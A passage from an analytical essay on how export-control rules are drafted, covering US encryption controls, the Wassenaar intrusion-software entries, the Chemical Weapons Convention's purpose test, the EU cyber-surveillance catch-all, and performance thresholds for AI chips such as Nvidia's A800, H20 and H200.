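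BIS's definition leaves out two kinds of interface. One works only with a fixed set of algorithms and key lengths, so the customer can't add a stronger cipher. The other is a general programming interface that accepts both cryptographic and non-cryptographic additions and contains no cryptography itself. If the mail program let any add-on change a message before sending it, whether to translate, compress or encrypt it, the company could say it had built a general interface, even though the customer could still add the Finnish cipher.

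This exception leaves a gap in the rule, but it is hard to see how drafters could have done without it. Dukhovni's pipes are general interfaces too, and a ban on all such interfaces would cover most software. With the exception, the rule stops companies from selling convenient interfaces made for ciphers and pushes them towards less convenient, general-purpose ones.

Companies disliked the controls on programming interfaces for cryptography. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export licensing* records that several commenters on the 1996 rule asked for easier treatment of these interfaces. The Bureau changed its treatment of open interfaces in October 2000 (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000).

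### Forty bits, then fifty-six

Key-length limits were the drafters' simplest way to tell acceptable encryption from unacceptable. They let exporters keep encryption in their products if it was weak enough. The limits were meant to approximate what American intelligence could read, but they soon stopped matching it. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the civil liberties group behind Bernstein's lawsuit, showed that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough that it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

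By October 2000 the limits had come to depend on the product and the type of encryption. According to the Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000), exporters could classify products themselves, after notifying officials, if the keys were no longer than 56 bits, or 64 bits for mass-market products. For systems such as RSA, which use different keys to lock and unlock a message, the limit was 512 bits. It was higher because an attacker can use shortcuts against those keys instead of trying them all.

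The answers count triple DES, which applies DES three times, as 168-bit encryption. A product that makes three weak passes, like the one in the Tansy example, therefore doesn't count as weak. But the limit applies to the product, so a customer who legally buys a single-DES program can still run it three times with three different keys.

By 2019, the control list used the phrase "in excess of 56 bits of symmetric key length, or equivalent". BIS's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019) replaced it with "described security algorithm", because there was no settled way to compare older encryption methods with new ones built to resist quantum computers. The new phrase refers to particular families of algorithms described in the list, most of them with a key-length limit. BIS acknowledged that commercial products already used the new methods and that no control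 covered them, so it added certain types to the list.

The omission probably mattered little in practice. The new methods mostly help two parties agree on a key, and a product that then encrypts messages with an ordinary 128-bit cipher exceeds the 56-bit limit anyway. That limit remains, but nearly all encryption in current use is stronger, so the limit now separates modern encryption from obsolete encryption and doesn't indicate what an intelligence service can read.

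### What the government gave up in 2000

Under the rules of January and October 2000, the United States largely stopped trying to keep strong encryption from foreign civilians. A company submitted its product for a technical review and could then use License Exception ENC, which lets exporters ship encryption without a separate licence for each sale. The exception covered non-government customers almost everywhere except seven countries under sanctions. For the 15 members of the European Union and eight other countries, it covered governments too, and exporters could ship as soon as they had requested a review. In these 23 countries, ENC also covered products with an open cryptographic interface.

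Key length lost most of its importance. A company with an approved 56-bit product could switch to 168 bits by sending a letter, if it changed nothing else about the encryption. The government also stopped reviewing foreign products that contained American encryption. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*, this included foreign products made with published source code, for which the rules now required little more than a notification.

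The official reason was that the European Union was creating a free-trade zone for encryption, and the administration had promised not to leave American exporters at a disadvantage. The administration kept the advance review, reports on some sales, and control over many sales to foreign governments. Officials learn from the review how products work, and from the reports where some of them go. This information may be useful to an intelligence service even when it can't read the messages.

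Officials remained strict about encryption that was present but switched off, which they called "dormant cryptography". They controlled both the product and whatever the customer needed to activate the encryption, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by shipping one version worldwide with the encryption disabled and selling the activation code separately.

### The present wording

ECCN 5A002 no longer treats dormant encryption that way. Its main paragraph, 5A002.a, covers equipment that meets all the conditions listed there, and a parallel entry covers software that performs the same functions.

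1. Its maker designed or modified it to use cryptography. BIS's *Identifying Encryption Items*, guidance from after a 2010 revision, says that BIS looks at the encryption an item uses "whether or not the code that performs the encryption is included".
2. The cryptography is "for data confidentiality". BIS's *Cryptography for Data Confidentiality* defines this as any cryptographic function outside a list of exceptions, which includes authentication, digital signatures, data integrity and copy protection. The film lock in the Tansy example would therefore be free.
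3. It has a "described security algorithm", such as a cipher that uses the same key at both ends and has a key longer than 56 bits.
4. The cryptographic capability is usable, somebody has activated it, or somebody can activate it by any means other than secure "cryptographic activation".
5. The product's main function is information security, communications, networking, computing, or storing or processing information. Some other products also qualify because of an encryption component inside them.

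The fourth condition deals with encryption that is switched off. BIS's *Cryptographic Activation* explains that the manufacturer must build the activation mechanism and tie it to a single copy of the product or a single customer. A licence key based on a serial number can qualify, but a universal password can't, because a leak would let people activate every copy. In a flowchart, BIS (2017) asked only whether the capability was usable without cryptographic activation. The present wording also requires the mechanism to be secure.

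A product whose encryption is securely switched off can now be exported without an encryption licence. Paragraph 5A002.b covers the token that switches the encryption on. The manufacturer therefore has to comply with the encryption rules when it supplies the token, by which time it knows who the customer is.

The table shows how the wording applies to the three cases and some variations. It leaves out the exemption for published software, which would cover several of them.

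| Export | Within 5A002? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kerberos with DES | no | a 56-bit key is not longer than 56 bits |
| Bones | no | nothing in it to use or activate |
| A hash function for checking files | no | it protects data integrity |
| Snuffle with a 128-bit key | yes | usable encryption for confidentiality |
| Mail program with an empty folder for strong ciphers | probably | designed to use them, and anyone can fill the folder |
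| Mail program with a general interface for add-ons | probably not | not designed for cryptography in particular |
| Program with strong encryption, securely switched off | no | the control applies to the token |

The empty folder is the hardest case. The company can argue that nobody can "activate" a capability that isn't there, and BIS says it doesn't control cryptography that can't be used. But the program is designed to use strong encryption, and a customer can add it without any secure step. BIS's older guidance and its continued use of the term "open cryptographic interface" both support controlling the program, although many such products can still be exported under ENC.

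The rule on activation comes closest to closing a gap, because the customer needs the token and only the manufacturer can supply it. But the rule depends on the lock holding, and a customer who breaks the lock has strong encryption that no official has reviewed. The rule on open interfaces mostly shifted the gap to general interfaces. The entry covers Snuffle, as the old munitions list did, but anyone can still export the hash function and leave the customer to write the wrapper.

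Bones would be free of export controls today, as its makers hoped it was in 1990, even if the missing cipher had a 256-bit key. To cover it, the drafters would have to control network software that contains no encryption and no special place to add any. Such a rule would also cover a great deal of ordinary software, and it would have delayed someone like Young only for the time needed to write the other 93% of the package.

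## What happened when rules named a function or a purpose?

The encryption entries specify a technique and then its purpose. In December 2013, governments tried instead to define software by what it does to somebody else's computer, whatever technique it uses. They did this in the shared control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 at the time) that coordinate their export controls. Members can change the list only by consensus, and each then writes the changes into its own law.

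Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the new entries to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with commercial software from Western companies. Campaigners pressed the British government, and Britain and France negotiated the additions. A typical target of the controls was the software package that the Italian company Hacking Team sold to police forces and intelligence agencies, which let an officer at a console infect a suspect's phone and collect what it sent back.

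### The definition of intrusion software

The text appears in BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Software is "intrusion software" only if somebody specially designed or modified it "to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools,' or to defeat 'protective countermeasures'". Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques that make it hard to run hostile code, such as sandboxing, which shuts a program off from the rest of the machine. The software must also do at least one of these things:

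- extract data from a computer or other networked device, or modify "system or user data";
- modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that it carries out instructions from outside.

Many exploits fit this description. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its developers didn't intend. But the entries controlled equipment and software for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, not exploits. So they covered the console but not the software it puts on the phone. If they had covered that software, a journalist would have exported a controlled item by taking an infected phone abroad. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb the trade in surveillance systems, not the exploits that security researchers use.

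Another entry covered "technology" for developing intrusion software, so an exporter could send an exploit abroad without a licence but might need one to send an explanation of how to build it.

### Why a bug report might need a licence

BIS proposed its version in May 2015. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, and the only exceptions were for work on behalf of the American government. BIS said the entries included penetration testing products. Penetration testers break into a client's network, with the client's permission, to find its weaknesses. Like spies, they need software that can launch exploits and control whatever gets in, so nobody can tell by examining the software whether its user has permission.

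BIS also planned to refuse most licences for items with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence deep in a system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Researchers look for these flaws so that the maker can fix them.

If a researcher in Boston found a flaw in a Korean phone, she could send the exploit itself and information about the flaw's causes without a licence, according to BIS's answers to public questions. She would need a licence to send the technical data required to make an exploit "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures". Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that manufacturers valued this information most, because they give low priority to flaws that a device's defences already block. A good bug report would therefore contain both information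 she could send freely and information that required a licence.

The deemed-export rule made matters worse. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign, and much of their work, including research on electricity-grid devices, was possible only under confidentiality agreements. Google's Martin and Willis (2015) estimated that the company would need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences to cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations between colleagues. Relying on the exclusion for published information was awkward, because publishing a flaw would also reveal it to criminals before anyone could fix it.

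The wording also covered several defensive tools that BIS hadn't had in mind. Antivirus companies run captured malware in a sealed environment to watch what it does, and the software they build for this is specially designed to "communicate with" intrusion software. Cisco had released a tool that broke into a piece of ransomware to recover its victims' files. Bratus thought this tool met the full definition of intrusion software, so any product specially designed to deliver it would be controlled.

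Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, blamed the definition itself. The drafters had wanted to describe a capability without referring to anyone's intent. But a program has no "standard execution path" apart from what its developers meant it to do, and nobody can reliably determine that from the code. He added that a security patch also changes the path in order to run external instructions.

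The patch is a weaker example than Bratus suggests. An ordinary patch doesn't hide from antivirus software or defeat countermeasures, so it meets only half the definition. Bratus replied that this evasion requirement narrows the definition little, because any exploit worth studying gets past current defences. That is a fair point about exploits, but it doesn't make patches intrusion software. His main argument still holds, because a rule that uses the word "standard" implicitly depends on somebody's intentions.

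*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) proposed a different wording for the definition of intrusion software. According to Motherboard's (2015) summary, the definition would be based on secretly stealing sensitive information from a target rather than on breaking into a computer. It would therefore not cover researchers' traditional demonstration, in which an exploit makes a Windows machine open its calculator.

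The American proposal was worse than it had to be. EFF (2015) complained that it went much further than Britain's version of the same controls, which didn't affect the reporting of security flaws. But security companies such as Symantec and FireEye also objected to the Wassenaar text itself, so a narrower American rule would not have satisfied everyone.

### The repair

BIS received almost 300 comments and dropped the proposal. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary said that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed. That December, the other Wassenaar members would not agree even to narrower language. A year later they accepted three changes, which BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes.

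1. The phrase "command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication with", so software that merely observes malware is easier to exclude.
2. The controls on technology no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
3. A note excludes products that only provide ordinary software updates.

The members kept the definition of intrusion software, including Bratus's "standard execution path", and narrowed the rules around it, mostly by making them depend on purpose. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", in order to fix it. The researcher in Boston can now send her full notes to the Korean manufacturer, but she may need a licence to send them to a foreign spyware company.

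The United States adopted the revised entries in October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. They came with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send these items to most of the world. An exporter can't use ACE in the following cases:

- The destination is one of a few countries under the strictest American restrictions.
- The recipient is a government body in a country on a longer list of security and weapons concerns. There are limited allowances for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
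- The recipient is a private organisation in one of the more worrying countries on that list, such as China. Banks, insurers, medical institutions and American subsidiaries are exempt, and so are vulnerability disclosure and incident response.
- The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item to interfere with information or systems "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator".

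The entry therefore names a function, while the exception depends on who the customer is and what the customer will do. The last condition concerns permission, which distinguishes a penetration tester from a spy.

### What "specially designed" means

The entries apply to items "specially designed" or modified for these jobs, and many other entries on the American list use the same phrase. Until October 2013, the EAR had no definition of the phrase that applied across the list. An exporter could argue that a part with other uses was not specially designed for a listed product, and an official could argue that it was.

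The current definition has two stages. The first covers anything whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function specified in the entry, as well as parts, accessories and software for use in or with a listed item. By itself, this stage would cover every screw in a fighter aircraft.

The second stage releases a part, accessory or piece of software that meets any of six conditions. It is released if officials have already classified it elsewhere, if it is a screw, washer or similarly basic part, or if it is equivalent to a part already in production for an unlisted product. It is also released if its developers made it for both listed and unlisted products, for no particular product, or only for products that are unlisted or under the lightest controls. The last three conditions depend on what the developers knew, and the exporter has to prove that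 knowledge with documents from the time of development.

A purpose test applies only after an item's properties have brought it within the rule. This puts the burden of proof on the maker, who has the evidence and can't easily create it after a doubtful customer has appeared. The purpose test never releases a complete machine, whose status depends on whether its properties match the entry.

### Three tools under the final wording

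A spyware console like Hacking Team's clearly falls within the entry, because its makers designed it to deliver and command intrusion software. ACE is rarely available for it. The phone's owner doesn't agree to be spied on, so on a literal reading even a sale to a friendly police force with a warrant needs a licence.

The new entry might not apply to an American console, however. If the console has strong encryption, the encryption entries take priority, and if its makers meant it for secretly intercepting communications, another old entry may require a licence for every country. The priority for encryption briefly created a loophole. The encryption exception, ENC, lacked ACE's condition about unauthorised use, so adding encryption to a hacking tool could make it easier to export. According to Mayer Brown (2022), BIS's final rule added matching language to ENC to close this loophole.

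BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) leaves a smaller gap. Software that both is intrusion software and commands other intrusion software counts only as intrusion software, which the new controls don't cover. A seller could try to move the command functions into the program that hides on a target's machine, but the customer would still need something to send commands from, and that would probably still be covered by the control entry.

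The entry covers a testing framework that launches exploits designed to escape detection, but not a scanner that finds weaknesses without exploiting them. A framework that everyone can download for free is outside the EAR. An exporter can send a commercial framework without encryption to a bank in Shanghai under ACE, but would need a licence to send it to a Chinese ministry. The exporter would also need a licence to send it to a private Chinese company that just wants to improve its security expertise, because BIS doesn't count this as disclosure or incident response. A tester who runs the framework from a server in the United States against a foreign client isn't exporting anything.

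An automatic updater delivers code to other people's machines and changes what they do, which is why people worried about it. The 2017 note excludes an updater if it works only with the authorisation of the owner or administrator, and if the updated software is neither intrusion software nor a tool for controlling it. Most updaters would probably have fallen outside the entry without the note, since nothing about them is specially suited to delivering intrusion software. For the same reason, a phone maker's ordinary updater would stay outside the entry even if a government later used it to install spyware, but it would come within the entry if somebody modified it for that purpose.

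### A narrower function rule

The 2013 list also had an entry for systems that watch whole networks. The FAQs describe equipment that taps a national or regional internet backbone, extracts large amounts of data, searches it for personal information and maps the relationships between users. The entry covers only products that have all the listed capabilities. It doesn't cover firewalls or systems that can handle only a campus network.

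BIS received far fewer comments on this entry in 2015. Few legitimate products do all these things, whereas software qualifies as intrusion software if it meets just one item from each half of that definition. A company could try to avoid a long list of required functions by selling the system in pieces, as Dukhovni proposed to do with chaffing. BIS noted that the EAR also forbid the export of a piece if the exporter intends somebody to combine it with others into the listed system. This rule about purpose allows the entry to stay narrow.

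### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on purpose more heavily than any of these export rules. It treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Under this test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, chlorine counts as a weapon when it is put in a bomb but not when it is used to treat water.

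The treaty's three schedules of named chemicals determine what states must declare and what inspectors check, and they set some limits on production and trade. They don't define what a chemical weapon is. In 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent, which was a chemical weapon even though it was not on any schedule. Member states added Novichok agents to the schedules the following year, which brought them under the rules on declarations and inspections.

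Such a broad definition works only because institutions exist to apply it. Every member has to make the ban part of its criminal law and set up a national authority, which collects declarations from companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checks the declarations and sends inspectors. A factory that uses more than a tonne a year of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ballpoint ink and mustard gas, has to declare it. An inspector can then compare the amount the factory used with the ink it produced. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice, though no member has ever done so.

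The Wassenaar Arrangement has no inspectors, and inspectors would find software much harder to check than chemicals. If a factory holds enough thiodiglycol to make ink for forty years, they have reason to suspect another purpose. A spyware customer needs only one copy whatever the purpose, so inspectors couldn't infer the purpose from the quantity.

Even with these institutions, the criterion has not stopped governments willing to break the treaty. International investigators concluded that Syrian forces dropped chlorine on civilians in 2014 and 2015, after Syria had joined. The criterion's breadth has also caused trouble in domestic law. American prosecutors charged a woman under the statute that implements the treaty because she had spread irritant chemicals on the door knob of her husband's lover. Her conduct fit the statute's wording, but in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme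 Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover a local crime of this kind.

### The European catch-all

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use items uses purpose as a test in two places. One is its definition of cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. This is close to what Bratus, Capelis and colleagues had wanted, because the definition is based on spying on people secretly rather than on breaking into machines.

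Article 5 deals with cyber-surveillance items that are not on the EU's control list. An exporter needs a licence if the national authority informs it that the items are or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. This notice resembles the American is-informed letter. If the exporter learns of such a use through its own checks, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

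Exporters wanted to know how much they had to check, and the European Commission responded with guidelines in *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2024/2659* (2024). Hughes Hubbard's *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch all controls* points out that these are not legally binding. The guidelines interpret "specially designed" to mean that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the design, though it need not be the only possible use. Helder, Klaui and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, advise exporters to review each transaction for possible misuse. One warning sign is marketing material that stresses covert capabilities. Such material is useful evidence against careless sellers, though careful sellers can reword it to avoid suspicion.

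Article 5 applies to an exporter only if both the product's design and its intended use meet the article's criteria. SIPRI notes that deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic, has many legitimate cybersecurity uses but also helps some surveillance tools work. If a company designs such equipment to block malware, it might later learn that a customer will use it to read opposition politicians' mail. Article 5 covers this use, but covert surveillance was not the main purpose of the design, so the company may have no duty under the article to report the sale. A member state could still restrict the sale under other powers.

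### Did exports change?

There is little evidence that any of these rules changed what companies exported. The EU has controlled exports of intrusion software since 2015, yet Hinck reported in 2018 that revelations of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators had continued. This doesn't show that the control had no effect, since some governments may have approved sales that campaigners found appalling.

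The control has at least given officials something to enforce. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general licence that let Hacking Team export to many countries. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But customers who can't buy from one company may buy from another, and neither case shows whether that happened.

In the United States, BIS expected its 2021 rule to lead to 170 additional licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. It estimated 120 of the applications by counting past shipments under existing entries. It estimated the other 50 more roughly, by applying a series of percentages to the value of American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services. This was an odd starting point because the EAR don't control services, and BIS didn't explain how it arrived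 at the final percentage.

Google alone had expected to file thousands of licence applications under the 2015 text, so the revision probably removed most of the burden. However, both figures are forecasts by interested parties, and nobody seems to have counted the bug reports that researchers withheld.

The number of applications under the new entries would not show what effect the entries had, even if BIS published it. BIS wrote in 2015 that most of the affected products had encryption and that it believed it was already controlling them, so many sales never appear under the new entries. Two weeks after publishing the 2021 rule, the United States also restricted exports to the Israeli spyware company NSO Group by name, so it is hard to attribute later changes in the spyware trade to the wording of a control list. The effects of the "specially designed" definition are also hard to isolate,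 because it came into force on the same day as a large transfer of military items from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's.

A useful study would compare sales to the same kinds of customer before and after a control, and include sellers in countries without one. The EU regulation requires the Commission to report on licence applications for cyber-surveillance items, the items' destinations and the decisions. Those reports could show how often officials refuse a licence, but they leave out companies that never apply.

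## What happened when rules set performance limits for chips?

The United States has used speed limits in its export controls on computers since the Cold War and on AI chips since 2022, and officials have had to keep rewriting them in both cases. Speed limits look like the most exact way to write an export control because an engineer can calculate a computer's speed from its design, but not what a customer will do with it.

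### Supercomputers and clusters

In the 1990s exporters needed a licence to send a computer to countries such as China, India and Russia if its speed exceeded a limit set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An Intel 386, a desktop processor from 1985, reached about 6 MTOPS. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, the limit in 1996 was 2,000 MTOPS for military customers in these countries and 7,000 for civilian ones. In August 2000 the government replaced both with a single limit of 28,000, which had risen to 190,000 by January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) lists seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

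The official reason for raising the limits was that computers kept getting faster. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gives this reason for one of the increases. Without the increases, the rule would soon have covered ordinary office machines. But the 2002 increase outpaced the market. The President's report to Congress, which relied on what the industry told officials, said that ten companies would be selling machines of about 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002. When GAO asked the companies, it found that only one was making them.

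Users could also link ordinary machines and divide a calculation among them. According to GAO, clusters built from readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that officials set in August 2000. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines could not keep this much computing power from other countries.

Clusters could not fully replace supercomputers, though. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. The State Department thought that clusters had made the controls ineffective, but a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not provide capabilities comparable to those of supercomputers. A cluster of office computers works well only when each machine can process its part of the problem without constantly needing results from the others.

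In 2004 a panel of government and industry experts agreed on a new measure, partly in response to GAO's criticism. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into the EAR. The measure counts only operations on 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for precise calculations. It multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for others. The result is given in weighted teraflops (WT), and the first limit was 0.75 WT. A vector computer reached this at about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and any other computer at 2.5 trillion.

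BIS chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters already ranked among the 500 fastest computers. The new measure did nothing to prevent clustering. BIS stopped trying to control the kind of computing that clusters could supply and concentrated on expensive special-order machines that clusters couldn't easily replace. The limit kept rising, including in BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), and by late 2023 it was 70 WT.

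The old measure had included operations on shorter numbers, which home computers used for video and sound. BIS dropped these operations because counting them could make a machine seem twice as good at scientific work as it was. That made sense in 2006, but AI models don't need very precise arithmetic, and chips designed for AI do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020 and used by many companies to train AI models, performs only about 20 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers. That is about 6 WT, well below the 2022 limit of 29.

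### Speed and a fast link

In October 2022 BIS wrote a new entry, 3A090, for AI chips. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

The second condition matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results throughout. A fast chip with a slow link is less useful in such a cluster.

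An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992. Its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The chip barely met both conditions, so the drafters probably chose the numbers with it in mind.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but had a link of only 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both its speed and link conditions, so the slower link exempted the A800. Nvidia then slowed the link on its next and much faster chip, the H100, and called the result the H800.

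Engineers can work around the slower link by dividing up a task so that the chips exchange less data, or by having the chips calculate while data is on its way. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which competed with leading American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then BIS had changed the rule, explaining in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

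Several companies told BIS that they couldn't calculate a chip's speed for the first condition, because the rule didn't define "operation" and the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed. A performance threshold gives exporters clear notice of which chips are controlled only if they all measure performance the same way.

### Total processing performance and density

The October 2023 rule replaced the first condition with total processing performance (TPP):

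TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what the chip does when it runs or trains a model. Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. So does one that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work with several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP. The exporter must also ignore any extra speed the chip gains by skipping zeros, which manufacturers like to advertise.

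The rule added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only processing silicon with modern, "non-planar" transistors. BIS wanted to prevent what it called the "workaround" of buying a larger number of smaller chips that together would be as powerful as a restricted one. Using density partly addresses this form of the cluster problem.

Suppose a chip has a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 750 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 8. Its maker could divide the design into three chips, each with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 250 square millimetres. Each would be far below the TPP limit of 4,800, and a customer could wire the three together. But each would still have a density of 8, and the rule restricts chips that dense if their TPP is 1,600 or more.

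| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

To sell the smaller chips freely, the maker would have to make each one larger than 625 square millimetres. Three of them would use at least two and a half times as much silicon as the original, and silicon is expensive. Dividing the design into four would also work, because a chip with a TPP of 1,500 is below every limit however dense it is, but the customer would then have to connect four chips instead of one.

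BIS's default was to refuse licences to export the data-centre chips in paragraph a to China. Exporters could send those in paragraph b without a licence if they notified BIS and waited 25 days, and officials didn't object.

The entry also has a rule based on a chip's purpose. It doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so a company can sell most gaming chips without measuring their density. BIS was trying to avoid controlling more and more consumer products as they got faster, as had happened with the MTOPS limits.

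The 2023 rule dropped the link test, as Hughes Hubbard points out. (BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the test, but the revised entry doesn't contain it.) Chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing only a chip's link, as with the A800, but a chip below the new limits could now have a link of any speed.

### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was a cut-down H100. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16), just under the 2,400 at which paragraph b.1 begins. Paragraph b.2 starts at a TPP of 1,600, but only for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20's density was about 2.9 because it kept the H100's area of about 814 square millimetres while much of its processing capacity was unavailable.

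| Chip | TPP | Link (gigabytes a second) | Memory (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

The last column shows how quickly each chip can read from its memory, which neither formula takes into account. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all 70 billion bytes for every token. An H20 needs 17.5 thousandths of a second for this, and an H100 needs about 21. The H20 can do the arithmetic for one token, about 140 billion operations, in only one thousandth of a second. It therefore spends most of its time waiting for the memory, and a faster processor wouldn't help much.

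For a single user, the H20 could therefore run this model slightly faster than an H100, even though it has 15% of the H100's TPP. The comparison changes when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them, so arithmetic takes up a larger share of the time. Training speed usually depends most on arithmetic, which the H20 does much more slowly than the H100.

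On 9 April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that somebody might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. In July it announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

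An is-informed letter let officials stop sales of Nvidia's H20 without changing the limits in 3A090 or first working out a new formula. The A800, by contrast, had been on sale for about a year before BIS changed the rule. But the letter also gave other companies less reason to trust published limits, because Nvidia had designed the H20 around one and learned afterwards that staying below it was not enough.

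### Was it evasion?

These redesigns are a different problem from smuggling. A company that designs a chip with a TPP of 2,368 breaks no law, and it can ask BIS to confirm the chip's classification before selling any. A dealer who orders H100s for a company in Malaysia and secretly sends them on to Shenzhen does break the law, and would do so even if the limit were twice as high.

Redesign and diversion also have different remedies. BIS added the density test in 2023 to deal with redesign. To deal with diversion, it required licences for more countries, and for companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they operate. It also published new warning signs for exporters. Smuggling is poor evidence that the limits don't work. If people will risk prison to get an H100 when they could legally buy an H20, the H20 is presumably worse for their purposes.

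Critics of the limits can still argue from the redesigns that officials will always be a year behind the chip designers. The government wanted to stop China from training advanced models with military uses, and the A800 was nearly as good for that as the A100. BIS described the 2023 changes as a way "to prevent technical workarounds".

The opposite view is that a company that sells a slower chip has done exactly what the rule required. By setting a limit of 2,400, the government accepts chips rated at 2,399. A Chinese company needs nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, and it has to house, power and connect all of them. Selling the slower chip also lets Nvidia keep its customers and gives Chinese chipmakers a competitor. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its restrictions might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers, but it didn't consider this a reason to abandon the restrictions.

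The critics are right about the A800. Nvidia lowered the chip's performance on the measure the rule used, but only slightly reduced the capability that measure was supposed to represent. The limit worked better for the H20, at least for training, because customers got a much slower processor. A per-chip limit makes training more expensive, but it can't prevent a determined buyer from making up the difference with more chips or more time. Limits on training compute instead count the total computation used.

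If BIS also wanted to control chips for running models, the 2023 rule failed at that too, because it didn't limit memory speed. BIS's explanation that year is mostly about training, but it also mentions "development and deployment", and an army has to run a model to use it. Running models has made up a larger share of AI computing since late 2024, as developers have built models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

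### The H200 and a list of conditions

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) set that limit in a rule that made exports easier. Five weeks earlier, on 8 December 2025, President Trump had announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the American government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 has the same TPP as an H100 and more than six times that of the H20, whose sale the government had stopped nine months before the rule.

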